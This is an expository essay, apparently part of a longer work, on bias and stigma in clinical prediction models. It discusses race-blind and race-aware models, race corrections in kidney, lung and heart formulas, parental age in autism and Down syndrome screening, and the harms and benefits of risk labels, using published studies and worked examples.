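### Colorectal cancer: fewer missed cases, more false alarms

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, trained race-blind and race-aware models from the start. The models predicted whether cancer would return within three years, using the records of 4,230 patients who had surgery in a Southern California health system between 2008 and 2013. Patients with a predicted risk of 5% or more would get closer follow-up. The table gives net benefit as a percentage of what a perfect model would achieve.

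| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,249 | 554 | 937 | 490 |
| Cancer returned within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Recurrences missed, blind | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, aware | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False positive rate, blind | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False positive rate, aware | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
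| Net benefit, blind | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Net benefit, aware | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |
| Net benefit of following everyone closely | 50.5% | 70.5% | 67.5% | 62.3% |

Both models had an overall AUC of 0.75, but the model without race was poorly calibrated for Black patients. It overestimated risk for those at low risk and underestimated it for those at high risk. Adding race corrected most of this error, which a developer who looked only at the overall AUC would have missed.

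Khor and colleagues conclude that omitting race can make a model less fair, but including it did not raise the net benefit for every group. A 5% threshold implies that one missed recurrence is as bad as 19 needless follow-ups. Of the roughly 76 Black patients who had a recurrence, the race-aware model found about one more than the race-blind model, but it also flagged about 47 more Black patients whose cancer did not return. That is more than 19 false alarms per extra recurrence found, so the net benefit fell. Among the Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, the race-aware model found about five more recurrences and raised about 75 more false alarms. That is fewer than 19 per extra recurrence, so the net benefit rose.

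These differences involve few patients, and the confidence intervals are wide. The best approach for Hispanic patients was to follow all of them closely without using either model. Khor and colleagues also trained a separate model for each group, which lowered the overall AUC to 0.73 and gave poor calibration for Asian patients, probably because the groups were too small.

### Opioid treatment: removing race left the gaps in place

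Removing race from a model may not help a group that the model treats badly. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, trained four kinds of model on records of 366,825 American outpatient treatments for opioid addiction between 2015 and 2019. The models used 25 facts known at admission to predict which patients would leave treatment early, so that clinics could offer them reminders, counselling or transport.

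Among patients who did not leave early, the models flagged Black patients more often than White patients, by 25 to 30 percentage points. Some gap is unavoidable, because 60% of Black patients' treatments ended early compared with 53% of White patients'. Race was an influential predictor of early departure in the best model, according to its SHAP scores. But when the researchers retrained the models without race, ethnicity, age and sex, overall performance hardly changed and the gaps between groups remained. Other predictors, such as region, employment and source of referral, apparently carried much of the same information.

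Another correction, called reweighing, worked better, but it required the researchers to know each patient's race. They weighted the training records so that race and outcome were no longer associated. In the best model, this cut the racial gap in false positive rates from 27 percentage points to 3, while accuracy fell only from 62.6% to 62.5%. Across the models and methods the researchers tried, however, a smaller gap often came with more false positives for one group, and sometimes for both.

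This result does not contradict the diabetes study. The blind diabetes model had only two predictors, and neither was a good proxy for race. Wang and colleagues also report overall performance and error rates, whereas the diabetes researchers measured calibration within each group. The colorectal study shows that calibration can worsen while overall AUC stays the same.

### When race makes up for poor records

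Including race can also improve a model when another predictor is less reliable in one group. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied a model of colorectal cancer risk that uses family history, which was a less reliable predictor for Black participants. Adjusting for race improved the predictions and increased the share of Black participants in the high-risk group.

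In an invented example, two groups are the same size, and 20% of each group has a family history of a disease. Those people have a 9% risk, and everyone else has a 3% risk. Group A's records contain every family history, but group B's contain only half. Among 100 people in group B, 90 have no recorded history, but ten of those have an unrecorded one, so the average risk of the 90 is (80 × 3% + 10 × 9%) / 90, or 3.7%. In group A, people without a recorded history have a 3% risk. A blind model would give both the pooled average of 3.4%. With a threshold of 3.5%, it would flag nobody without a recorded history, although the average risk of those in group B is above the threshold.

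The groups in this example have identical biology and the same true family histories. The group variable only indicates how reliable a blank family-history field is. This weakens the argument that a race adjustment must treat the effects of disadvantage as biological. But it also suggests that asking every patient about family history more carefully would be a better remedy, because an adjustment raises the estimate for everyone in group B without a recorded history, including the eight in nine who truly have no family history.

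### Kidney, lung and heart formulas without race

Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Black Americans have higher average creatinine levels. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a review, describes how developers of the estimating equations attributed this to greater muscle mass and raised Black patients' estimates by about 16%. American transplant programmes generally let patients start accumulating waiting time when the estimate falls to 20. With a factor of 1.159, a Black patient with an uncorrected estimate of 18 had a corrected one of 20.9 and could not yet start, and the same was true for every Black patient with an uncorrected estimate between 17.3 and 20. Black patients with uncorrected estimates between 51.8 and 60 similarly stayed above 60, the usual cut-off for chronic kidney disease.

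Removing the factor therefore helped Black patients near these cut-offs. From 2023, the American transplant network also required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed. But the new standard equation is a single curve fitted to everyone, not the old equation with the factor deleted. Such a curve tends to underestimate kidney function in Black patients and overestimate it in others. Khor and colleagues cite studies in which an equation without race underestimated kidney function more in Black than in White patients. A Black patient might then join the transplant list sooner but also get too low a dose of a drug that the kidneys clear, while a White patient near a cut-off might no longer be diagnosed with kidney disease. The new equation also makes the difference in kidney failure between Black and White patients with the same estimate look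 smaller, which Khor and colleagues fear could draw attention away from it.

Lung tests compare how much air a person can breathe out with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. American machines lowered the expected amount by 10% to 15% for Black patients and 4% to 6% for Asian patients. Suppose a Black man breathes out 3 litres and the expected amount without correction is 4 litres. He is at 75% of the expected amount, but a 12% correction lowers that amount to 3.52 litres and puts him at 85%. If a clinic treats anything below 80% as impaired, the correction changes his result from impaired to normal.

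In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended using expected lung function values that don't vary by race. Averaging across racial groups raises the expected values for Black patients and lowers them for White patients, so more Black patients and fewer White patients will count as impaired. A Black patient could then get earlier treatment or a disability payment, but could also be ruled out of an operation or a physically demanding job.

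To estimate the risk of heart disease, American doctors used equations from 2013 that required the patient's race. In an essay for Undark, *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an internist recalls how awkward it was to guess a patient's race, or ask for it, at the end of a visit, and welcomes new guidelines that make this unnecessary. The PREVENT equations are the main replacement. Au and colleagues audited the basic version in Southern California. If the errors they found held at every level of risk, an estimate of 7.5% would mean an actual risk of about 6.4% for an Asian adult and 8.9% for a White one. Some White patients would go without a drug that the guidelines intend them to have, and some Asian patients would take one they need less.

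The audit alone cannot show how much of this error comes from leaving race out, because the people in one Californian health system may differ from those in the original data in other ways. The older equations, which included race, could also have been wrong for them.

### Replacing race with what it stands for

Replacing race works best when researchers know which cause it stands for and can measure that cause. The index that American hospitals use to judge donated kidneys raised the predicted risk of failure by about 20% if the donor was Black, compared with 14% if the donor had diabetes. Vyas and colleagues report a proposal to replace race with the donor's *APOL1* genotype, a genetic risk factor associated with ancestry. The index would then no longer raise the predicted risk for Black donors without the risky variants. To estimate kidney function without using race, researchers can add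 a second blood marker, cystatin C. Khor and colleagues cite this kind of work and a revised calculator for urinary infections in children as cases where developers replaced race without losing accuracy within groups.

When race is a proxy for social conditions, developers often use a deprivation index instead, which scores a neighbourhood on facts such as income, education and housing. The index describes conditions that policy could change, and nobody has to ask patients their race. But every household in the area gets the same score. Suppose a disease affects 4% of poor families and 2% of others. In a neighbourhood where 60% of families are poor, the average risk is 3.2%, and in one where 10% are poor it is 2.2%. A model that uses only the neighbourhood gives a poor family in the richer area a risk of 2.2%, just over half its real risk, and gives a better-off family in the poorer area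 a risk of 3.2% when its real risk is 2%.

The index can also fail to capture what makes risk differ by race. Coots and colleagues built a broader race-blind model of diabetes that included family history, waist size, income, health insurance and food security. Its errors still differed by race, so these facts did not capture whatever raises diabetes risk among Asian Americans at a given weight. The fuller PREVENT equations, which can use a deprivation score, were nearly right for Asian adults in the Californian audit but even further off for White adults.

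In segregated areas, a deprivation index is strongly correlated with race, so a clinic that uses it instead of race may still treat racial groups differently.

### Keeping, removing or replacing parental age

In Down syndrome screening, the mother's age meets the criteria that Vyas and colleagues propose for race. The evidence is strong, the mechanism is known, and using her age gives older women information they would otherwise lack. Removing it would mislead both older and younger women. Suppose the average risk before screening is 1 in 600 and the clinic offers a diagnostic test at 1 in 150. A woman of 40 whose marker results are neutral has a risk of 1 in 86, but a calculation without her age would give 1 in 600, and she would not be offered the test. A woman of 25 whose results have a likelihood ratio of 5 has a risk of 1 in 269, but a calculation without her age would give 1 in 121,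 and she would be offered a test that carries hazards.

The mother's age remains useful even when a more direct measurement is available. Consider a hypothetical test of fetal DNA in the mother's blood that detects 99% of affected pregnancies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, giving a likelihood ratio of 990. Starting from the risks at birth, a positive result would mean a 42% chance of Down syndrome at age 25 and a 92% chance at 40. The younger woman would therefore have much more reason to want a confirmatory test before making any decision.

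The case for keeping parental age in an autism model is weaker, because the cause of the association is uncertain. Removing the mother's age from the Israeli model would hardly affect its ranking and would mainly understate the risk for children of the oldest mothers. The reasoning about diabetes screening applies to these children too. Suppose a clinic refers children with a risk of 5% or more, and mothers aged 40 or over have 1.56 times the odds, as in Denmark. Removing the mother's age would change the advice only for children of these mothers whose other facts put their risk between about 3.3% and 5%. Even those just below 5% would have a corrected risk of 7.6%, so the expected net gain from referring them would be about half the cost of an assessment.

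That small gain depends on the children of older mothers actually being autistic more often. If their mothers are only better at obtaining a diagnosis, the clinic would be giving assessments to children who need them less. If assessments were scarce, using parental age would do more good or more harm, depending on whether the association with autism is real, so the clinic would first need to check it by assessing children directly.

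Developers could also replace the mother's age with the factors it may stand in for. Recording the father's age would be cheap, but sequencing his sperm would add little. Parents' income and education could help explain why age predicts a diagnosis, but a model that ranked children using them might put those from richer families first.

For autism, the better replacement for the mother's age is the child's own behavior. Words, gestures and play are far more informative about a particular child, and using them doesn't mark a family as risky before anyone has seen a problem. They can't be observed at birth, but the mother's age alone is too weak a predictor to justify referring a newborn. A check in the second year would still leave time for support to start before age three.

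Direct signs depend on someone noticing and recording them. If a nurse and a mother share no language, or the family misses visits, a blank field for "uses more than ten words" may mean that nobody asked. Treating the blank as a missed milestone will raise false alarms in these families, while treating it as normal development will miss autistic children. Developers should check for both errors by group. An adjustment might help for a while, as it did with family history, but the lasting remedy is to collect the missing information by providing interpreters and follow-up appointments.

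## How a prediction can stigmatise a person, a family or a group

A clinic that flags a child also labels the child, and people react to the label as well as to the risk. A nurse may expect less of a toddler whose file contains the words "high risk of autism". A grandmother may ask the parents why they waited so long to have children. Neither reaction depends on whether the model is accurate or treats groups fairly.

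### What stigma is

In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman traced the word to the ancient Greek practice of cutting or burning signs into the bodies of slaves, criminals and traitors to warn others about them. He used it for an attribute that is "deeply discrediting" and reduces its bearer in other people's minds "from a whole and usual person to a tainted, discounted one". An attribute does this only in combination with a stereotype, so its effect depends on the setting. In some jobs, people without a degree hide the fact, while in others the few who have a degree hide that. Similarly, a first-time mother of 40 may be unremarkable in a large city but gossiped about in a village where most women have children in their twenties.

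Goffman also distinguished people whose mark others can see or already know about from people whose mark others might discover. A risk score is a mark of the second kind, so the patient, or the parents of a flagged child, must decide whom to tell.

Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, offered a fuller definition that many researchers now use. On their account, stigma has four components, which come together only when the people doing the stigmatising have power over the others:

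| Part of the definition | How it could follow an autism flag |
|---|---|
| Labelling | A clinic records a baby as "high risk" |
| Stereotyping | Staff at a nursery associate the label with violent or unreachable children |
| Separation of "them" from "us" | Other parents talk about the flagged child and the "normal" ones |
| Status loss and discrimination | The nursery turns the child away, or a teacher gives the child less attention |
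| Power | The nursery controls the places, and the clinic controls the record |

Link and Phelan chose the word "label" because other people attach it and it may be false, whereas words such as "mark" and "condition" imply that the person really has the trait. They illustrate the role of power with psychiatric patients who call some of their clinicians "pill pushers". The patients may think these clinicians are cold and arrogant, joke about them and avoid them, but they lack the power to deprive the clinicians of jobs or homes, so the clinicians do not become a stigmatised group.

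### How stigma differs from unfairness, discrimination and distress

A model can be unfair without stigmatising anyone. The algorithm that ranked patients by expected spending put sicker Black patients behind healthier White ones. The Black patients lost a chance of extra care, but their low scores did not link them to any stereotype.

Discrimination is one component of stigma, but it can occur without the others. An insurer might charge older mothers more because their care costs more, without thinking less of them. Stigma can also do harm when nobody discriminates against a person directly. Link and Phelan describe how people learn as children that others look down on mental illness. If they later become ill, they expect rejection and may act defensively or avoid company. They can lose friends, confidence and income as a result. Institutions can do harm too, for example when governments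 spend less on research into a despised illness.

Many medical results cause distress without any loss of standing. A woman who learns that her ovarian tumour may be malignant will be frightened, but her neighbours are unlikely to think less of her. A newborn baby flagged as at risk of a disease is not distressed by the flag, but can lose standing as soon as the adults around the baby lower their expectations.

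### A model that makes no mistakes

The clinic in the earlier example screened 10,000 children of younger parents, 100 of them autistic, and 10,000 children of older parents, 300 of them autistic. If its model were perfect, it would flag those 400 children at birth and nobody else, and it would meet every fairness criterion except equal flagging rates.

This model could still stigmatise the flagged children, their parents, and older parents as a group. The 400 children would carry the label for a year or more before anyone could see a sign of autism. In that time, adults might treat an ordinary tantrum as a symptom, or stop trying to teach a child to share. People might tell the parents that they caused the condition by waiting to have children. Older parents in general might get a reputation for having defective children, because 300 of the 400 flagged children have older parents. It would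 be a mistake to infer from this that most children of older parents are flagged, since 97% are not.

Better data could not prevent this harm, because every prediction is already correct, and an audit of the model's errors by group would find nothing to fix. The clinic could reduce the harm only by changing who learns of the flag, how it words the result, or what people believe about autism and older parents.

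### The flagged person

Real models also label people who do not have the condition, and when the condition is rare, they are usually most of the people labelled. Loch, Lopes-Rocha and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies*, explain why this matters more for mental illness than for most physical disease. In 2018 a doctor saw a suspicious spot on the football commentator Mark Lawrenson's face on television and wrote to the BBC. It was skin cancer, and Lawrenson later invited the doctor onto the programme to thank him. A viewer who wrote in to say that a presenter seemed likely to develop schizophrenia would be unlikely to get the same welcome.

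The same error rate can be tolerable for one disease and harmful for another. Loch and colleagues note that health services routinely use the smear test for cervical cancer, although its false positive rate is around 20%. Some small studies suggest that software analysing speech could predict psychosis about as accurately. Loch and colleagues would still hesitate to use it, because the label is so damaging and doctors are unsure how to treat people who have not yet developed psychosis.

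A later assessment may not remove the label. Goffman observed that after people have a blemish repaired, others often see them as people who used to have one. Similarly, a child once labelled "high risk" may still be known for that label after a specialist finds them unaffected at age three.

For *Parent attitudes towards predictive testing for autism in the first year*, Washington, Mercer and colleagues (2024) interviewed parents of infants about a hypothetical brain scan at six to twelve months of age that would predict autism. One feared that a child with the label might face discrimination and that the label would be hard to remove. Another wondered whether the family would be "enabling the autism by accommodating more for it". A third expected to "lose all hope and not put as much effort in" after a prediction of severe autism. Even a correct prediction could harm the child if it led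 the parent to do less of what might help.

### Blaming the parents

Stigma can reach parents in two ways. One is what Goffman called courtesy stigma, which spreads from a person to those close to them. He quotes a letter to a newspaper from a girl of 12 whose classmates avoided her because her father had been in prison. Parents of disabled children share some of their child's discredit in the same way. The other is blame, in which people attribute the child's condition to the parents' conduct. Goffman wrote that people may regard a defect as "just retribution for something he or his parents or his tribe did".

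Using parental age in a model can lead people to blame the parents. A doctor explaining a flag based on a missed milestone talks about the child, but an honest explanation of a flag based partly on the mother's age includes something she did. Loch and colleagues write that people who see mental illness as biological tend to fear the patient, while those who see it as psychological or social tend to blame the patient. Parental age can prompt both reactions, because ageing eggs and sperm are biological but the timing of a birth looks like a choice.

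Blaming older mothers for a child's autism has little basis. With a risk of 2% for children of mothers aged 25 to 29, the Danish odds ratio implies a risk of about 3.1% for children of mothers aged 40 or over. Even if the mother's age caused the whole difference, roughly two in three of the older mothers' autistic children would have been autistic anyway (2 divided by 3.1). After adjustment for the father's age, the figure is more than three in four. Age may not cause the remaining cases either, since parents who carry more inherited liability may have children later.

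Derek Parfit's non-identity problem also raises a philosophical difficulty. A woman who has a child at 40 has a different child, from a different egg and sperm, than she would have had at 28. It is therefore hard to say that she harmed her child by waiting, although a prospective parent may still have reasons to prefer the lower risk.

The mother's age does cause most of the rise in the risk of Down syndrome, but that does not mean she is to blame. Women have children late for reasons such as meeting a partner late, having earlier miscarriages, being unable to afford a child sooner or wanting to wait. When the mother is 40, 85 of every 86 births are unaffected.

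There is little direct evidence on how often people blame parents for their age. *Parental Perceptions of Community and Professional Attitudes Toward Autism* describes parents who were at least 50 when they took part and whose autistic children were adults. They remembered more negative attitudes than positive ones, including prejudice from neighbours and indifference from professionals, which supports the idea of courtesy stigma. But some of these parents may have had their children young, so the study does not show whether people who have children late are blamed more.

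### Everyone who shares the predictor

A demographic predictor spreads suspicion more widely than a symptom does:

| | A missed milestone | A mother aged 40 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it describes | The child | Someone else |
| Whether it can change | Yes, the child may catch up | No |
| Who shares it | Children with the same difficulty | Every child of a mother that age, about 97% of whom are not autistic |
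| What help it suggests | Support with speech or play | None in particular |

Suspicion based on a child's late speech can end when the child starts talking. An older mother's age at the birth never changes, so neither she nor her child can leave behind a suspicion based on it. An unaffected family may also feel the suspicion after reading in a newspaper that a model uses parental age, even if the model was never applied to them.

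Watts, D'Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Stigmatized individuals*, discuss algorithms that predict whether psychiatric patients will commit crimes, and argue that models should not depend on characteristics that people cannot change. This rule is attractive when people can lose their freedom because of a high score. But it goes too far as a general rule for medicine, because it would remove the mother's age from Down syndrome screening, where the information helps the woman herself. How a clinic treats people with a trait matters more than whether they can change it.

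Link and Phelan's condition that stigma depends on power also suggests that older parents are less vulnerable than they first appear. Many are well educated and well paid, and can demand a second opinion or ignore a rude remark. They are unlikely to lose housing or work because of a stereotype. But in Denmark, many men who became fathers late were unemployed or had very low incomes, and these men have less protection.

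Autistic people are more exposed to stigma because much of the public already has a negative view of them, which a prediction would attach to a baby. *Gender and family-role portrayals of autism in British newspapers* (2024) found that the texts it analysed predominantly presented autism as a deficit, disorder or disability, and that some linked it to violence or abuse. If a clinic presents a high probability of autism as bad news, it repeats that negative judgement about every autistic person, including those no model has scored.

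### Evidence from the psychosis-risk label

The closest existing parallel to an early autism flag is the label "clinical high risk for psychosis". Clinicians give it to people who have mild or brief psychotic symptoms, such as hearing faint voices that they suspect are not real, or who have a family history of psychosis and are functioning worse than before. About 25% of them develop a psychotic disorder within three years, so most carry the label without developing the disorder in that time.

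Yang, Grivel and colleagues (2025), in *Parsing stigma's relationship with the psychosocial functioning of youth*, tried to separate the effect of being labelled at risk of psychosis from the effect of the symptoms. They recruited 150 people aged 12 to 35 at three American clinics between 2013 and 2016, typically less than a month after the clinic had identified them. The main analysis covers the 113 who knew or believed that they were at risk. Participants answered matching sets of questions about "being told I am at-risk for or developing psychosis" and about "my symptoms and experiences".

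| Average score | About the label | About the symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Shame (3 to 12) | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Secrecy (0 to 5) | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Unfair treatment by others (5 to 25) | 9.7 | 10.0 |

Participants felt more ashamed of their symptoms than of the label, but kept the label more secret. The small difference in unfair treatment could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues looked for links between these scores and self-esteem, quality of life and loss of friends, adjusting for symptom severity. They found nine links. Eight involved stigma about symptoms, and the ninth was between unfair treatment because of the label and lower self-esteem.

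This is good news for clinics that use the label, but the study measured everything at one time, so low self-esteem could have made people more alert to unfair treatment. The participants had known about the label only briefly, and all had sought help. Another 37 people, a quarter of the full sample, did not regard themselves as at risk, and some of them may have rejected the label because they found it threatening.

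The result also does not apply to newborns. People at clinical high risk already have experiences that frighten or embarrass them, so the label adds to an existing stigma and may explain it. A baby flagged because of parental age has no symptoms, so any stigma would have to come from the label.

Yang and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which psychosis-related labels, including "at risk", made people fear violence and want to keep their distance about as much as a diagnosis of schizophrenia did. Symptoms without a label had a similar effect. Link and Phelan describe a 1987 experiment that shows how a label triggers a stereotype. Participants read about a man who was either a former mental patient or a former back-pain patient. Those who believed that mental patients were dangerous rejected him only when he was described as a former mental patient.

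Information and wording can weaken the reaction. In one of the studies that Yang and colleagues cite, young adults wanted to keep less distance from a person at risk after they learned how many such people develop psychosis. Koren, Radin-Gilboa and colleagues (2018), in *Can the stigmatizing risks of the 'at-risk' state be reduced*, proposed naming the healthy function that is at risk instead of the illness. They point out that doctors say "high-risk pregnancy", not "miscarriage risk syndrome". They tested the idea on 125 members of the public, who read about an adolescent with mild or severe early symptoms, and on mental health professionals in a second study. They call the results promising, but these were pilot studies of reactions to a written description, and a new name can take on the old stereotype once people learn what it refers to.

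### What patients think of risk prediction

Patients are often willing to accept predictions about their mental health. In *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm*, Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022) interviewed 62 patients of three American health systems about models that estimate the risk of a suicide attempt from medical records. At first, 42 were positive, 12 were ambivalent and 8 were opposed. Many saw no difference between predicting suicide risk and predicting cancer or heart disease. Fifty found it acceptable for the health system to contact people at risk.

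Thirteen of them feared that a flag could lead to coercion, such as detention in hospital, and some of these had already been forcibly admitted or had police visit their home. A second group of 13, which included one person from the first, thought that a call could itself cause anxiety or suicidal thoughts. Yarborough and colleagues cite a review which found that talking about suicide may reduce such thoughts. One patient feared that companies would use the scores to refuse people insurance or care. Most wanted to hear about their risk from a therapist they already knew who was trained in suicide prevention.

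Two of the health systems were already testing a model. One flagged the 5% of patients at highest risk before appointments at a mental health clinic, and the other phoned the 2.5% at highest risk in a care programme. Most of these patients described the conversation as normal or caring, and none reported that it had made them worse. But the clinicians had deliberately not mentioned the model, so most patients didn't know about it. Their answers show that people can accept a question about suicide from someone they trust, but not how it feels to learn that an algorithm has ranked you among the most likely to attempt it.

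People respond less favourably when asked about knowing their own future. In *Attitudes towards Risk Prediction in a Help Seeking Population*, Mantell, Baumeister and colleagues (2021) surveyed 269 people who had just contacted a centre for the early detection of mental disorders in Cologne, Munich or Dresden. A written question described a method that could predict which physical or mental diseases a person would get. Of those who answered, 49% would use it, 35% would not, 10% would under certain conditions and 6% had no clear view.

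People gave opposite answers based on the same values. Some wanted a prediction to keep control of their lives, and others refused one because it would take control away. The most common reason for refusing was the emotional burden. One person wrote, "No, because then I'll be just waiting to become ill". Others feared that knowing would bring on the disease. Those who set conditions mostly wanted to know only about treatable diseases. These answers concern distress more than stigma, and they are guesses about a method that does not exist. Still, they suggest that a clinic should not assume that everyone wants to know, even among people who have already sought help.

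### Predicting autism: parents and autistic people

Washington and colleagues conducted 55 interviews, 30 with parents who already had an autistic child and 25 with parents who did not. Only one parent would have refused the test in all circumstances, though several would want it only if they were already worried. Most hoped to start therapy sooner, join waiting lists or prepare emotionally.

The researchers also asked which mistake would be worse. Of the 47 parents whose answers they counted, 35 would find a false negative more stressful than a false positive, because the child would have missed early help. "What's the problem with extra therapies", one asked. The interviewers did not give accuracy figures, which weakens the support these answers seem to give for a low threshold and many flags. A parent who imagines one wrong result might answer differently after learning that nine in ten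 flags would be wrong, as they would be for a model such as AutMedAI in the general population. The parents of autistic children had also volunteered for a brain-imaging study, so they were probably keener on testing than most.

Parents cannot speak for people with the predicted condition. *Ethical dimensions of translational developmental neuroscience research in autism* (2021) describes a disagreement about the purpose of prediction. Many early interventions aim to make a later diagnosis less likely. Not all supporters of neurodiversity, who regard autism as a form of human variation in which people can flourish, accept this aim. Some would prefer research into how autistic people develop in their own way. They distinguish between using a prediction to help a child communicate and using it to try to make the child less autistic. The article also warns that uncertain early findings can make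 parents needlessly anxious or take away their hope, especially when researchers have no help to offer.

The purpose of a dataset can alarm the people in it, as happened in the United States in 2025. In April the director of the National Institutes of Health, Jay Bhattacharya, described a plan to combine medical records from government programmes, insurers, pharmacies and other sources for research into autism. News reports said the plan would include a registry of autistic people. Days earlier the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had said that autism destroys families and that many autistic children would never hold a job. Autistic people and advocacy groups objected to the loss of privacy and to a possible government list. The health department then denied it was creating a registry, and in May the government announced a shared data platform for research that would begin with autism.

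Researchers need large datasets, and the Danish and Swedish registers supplied most of the reliable evidence on parental age. But the same records could be used to find causes, to plan services or to single people out, and Kennedy's remarks had already provided a stereotype. In Link and Phelan's terms, the government had the power to stigmatise the people it labelled. Families that distrust the government may also avoid an assessment to stay out of the records, which would add to the missing diagnoses and make the data less reliable.

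### The benefits of a label at 35

An age label can also help the people who receive it. American doctors say a woman is of "advanced maternal age" if she will be 35 or over on her due date. This cutoff was first used to guide the offer of invasive tests for Down syndrome. In *Association of Prenatal Care Services, Maternal Morbidity, and Perinatal Mortality*, Geiger, Clapp and Cohen (2021) investigated how prenatal care and the health of mothers and babies differ at the cutoff.

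The study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just below and just above an arbitrary cut-off. A woman who turns 35 a month before her due date has almost the same biological risk as one who turns 35 a month after it, but only the first is labelled as being of "advanced maternal age". If care or outcomes change abruptly at 35, the label is the likely reason.

The data came from a large commercial insurer's claims between 2008 and 2019 and covered 51,290 deliveries with a due date within 120 days of the mother's 35th birthday. Geiger and colleagues left out women whose birthday fell within seven days of the due date, because the records gave the length of pregnancy only in weeks. They fitted a trend in each outcome against the number of days from the birthday and measured the jump at the line. Deliveries closer to the line counted for more, with

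weight = 1 − (days from the line) / 120,

so a woman 12 days away had a weight of 0.9 and a woman 108 days away had a weight of 0.1. They adjusted for diabetes, high blood pressure, obesity, twins, and the place and date of the birth.

| Outcome | Average just under 35 | Jump at 35, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed ultrasound scan | 43.2% | +15.7 (13.7 to 17.7) |
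| Test of fetal DNA in the mother's blood | 14.8% | +9.4 (8.0 to 10.8) |
| Monitoring of the fetus before birth | 51.9% | +4.9 (2.8 to 6.9) |
| Visit to a specialist in high-risk pregnancy | 49.8% | +4.3 (2.3 to 6.3) |
| Severe illness in the mother | 3.5% | −0.3 (−1.1 to 0.5) |
| Early birth or low birth weight | 12.9% | +0.4 (−1.0 to 1.8) |
| Death of the baby around birth | 0.9% | −0.39 (−0.77 to −0.01) |

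The last row shows 3.9 fewer deaths per 1,000 deliveries, with a plausible range from 0.1 to 7.7, counting fetal deaths from 28 weeks of pregnancy and deaths in the first week of life. The share of women with a diagnosis code for an "elderly" pregnancy also rose by 50 percentage points at the age cutoff.

Several checks support the design. Neither the number of deliveries nor the women's characteristics jumped at 35. When Geiger and colleagues repeated the analysis at other ages, where no jump should exist, 8 of 128 tests were statistically significant, close to the six or so expected by chance.

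The size of the effect on deaths is less convincing. The raw death rates were almost equal, at 9.4 per 1,000 below the line (245 of 26,108) and 9.0 above it (227 of 25,182). The gap of 3.9 appears only in the fitted trends at the line, which give about 9.9 just below it and 6.0 just above. For the rate above the line to average 9.0 over the next four months, it would have to climb from 6.0 much faster than four months of ageing could explain. In low-risk pregnancies, the estimated reduction is 88%, which is hard to attribute to a moderate increase in monitoring.

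The extra care also reached too few women to account easily for the whole effect. The label led to detailed scans for about 157 more women per 1,000. At average risk, only one or two of their deliveries would have ended in a death, so the scans alone could not have prevented 3.9 deaths. Doctors may have made other changes that the claims did not record, such as inducing labour earlier. Geiger and colleagues could not identify which change helped. The true benefit is probably smaller than 3.9 deaths averted per 1,000 deliveries, but even one would matter.

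The study gives evidence of a benefit from an age label, but it did not measure stigma, such as whether the label upset women, whether anyone treated them with less respect, or whether they felt to blame when something went wrong. It also covered only insured women, mostly from urban, higher-income areas, and its findings apply only to women close to 35.

Some doctors and patients are trying to remove insulting language from the care of older pregnant women without losing the care itself. Axios' *Not "geriatric"* describes efforts in 2024 to replace the phrase "geriatric pregnancy" with "35+ pregnancy". In a poll by Peanut, a social app for women that recommends the newer term, 40% of users in their mid-thirties and above had noticed better language from health professionals. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists now advises doctors to consider risk in five-year age bands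 instead of placing everyone over 35 in one group. The bands better reflect the gradual rise in risk with age, and a woman of 35 no longer shares a label with a woman of 45.

### When early help outweighs the label

People who favour early prediction often argue that a label is a small price for early help. That can be true, and a simple calculation shows what it requires. Suppose the label does an average harm H to everyone who receives it, and early help brings a benefit B to each affected person. Flagging does more good than harm if

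PPV × B > H.

At a positive predictive value (PPV) of 25%, as with the criteria for psychosis risk, the benefit to an affected person must be more than four times the harm of the label for the prediction to do more good than harm. At 10%, it must be more than ten times. This calculation ignores any help unaffected people get from the extra attention, and any harm from unnecessary treatment.

The age-35 line probably passes this test. If it averts 3.9 deaths per 1,000 women labelled, about 256 women are called "of advanced maternal age" for each death averted, and few people would refuse the label on those terms. At the lowest plausible effect, the number would be 10,000, and it would be less obvious that the line passes.

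An autism flag at birth fails for now, however accurate it is, because B is close to zero. Washington and colleagues cite three reviews of very early programmes, which found small effects that could be due to chance, and report that clinics do not yet offer any autism-specific help in the first year. A flagged baby could have the label for months or years without getting any help. The case for flagging is stronger in the second year, when the child's behaviour can confirm or remove the suspicion. Leaving parental age out of the prediction at that stage also spares parents from being told that their age contributed.

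The harm H also depends on who sees the score. There may be almost no stigma if only a nurse sees it and uses it to arrange a routine check, as in the two suicide-prevention pilots. But if patients don't know about the score, they cannot question or refuse it. If schools, insurers or government departments can read the record that contains the score, the patient loses control over who learns of it. For a child, this happens before they are old enough to make that decision themselves. A clinic could tell parents about the flag, limit access to the staff who act on it, and mark it as resolved once a specialist has seen the child.

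Wording has a smaller effect but is easy to change. "Your baby is high risk for autism" presents a probability as a trait. A nurse could instead tell parents that about 3 in 100 children with mothers of this age are autistic and 97 are not, and that the nurse will check the child's speech and play at 18 months. Link and Phelan point out that people say someone "has" cancer but "is" a schizophrenic, as if the illness were the whole person.

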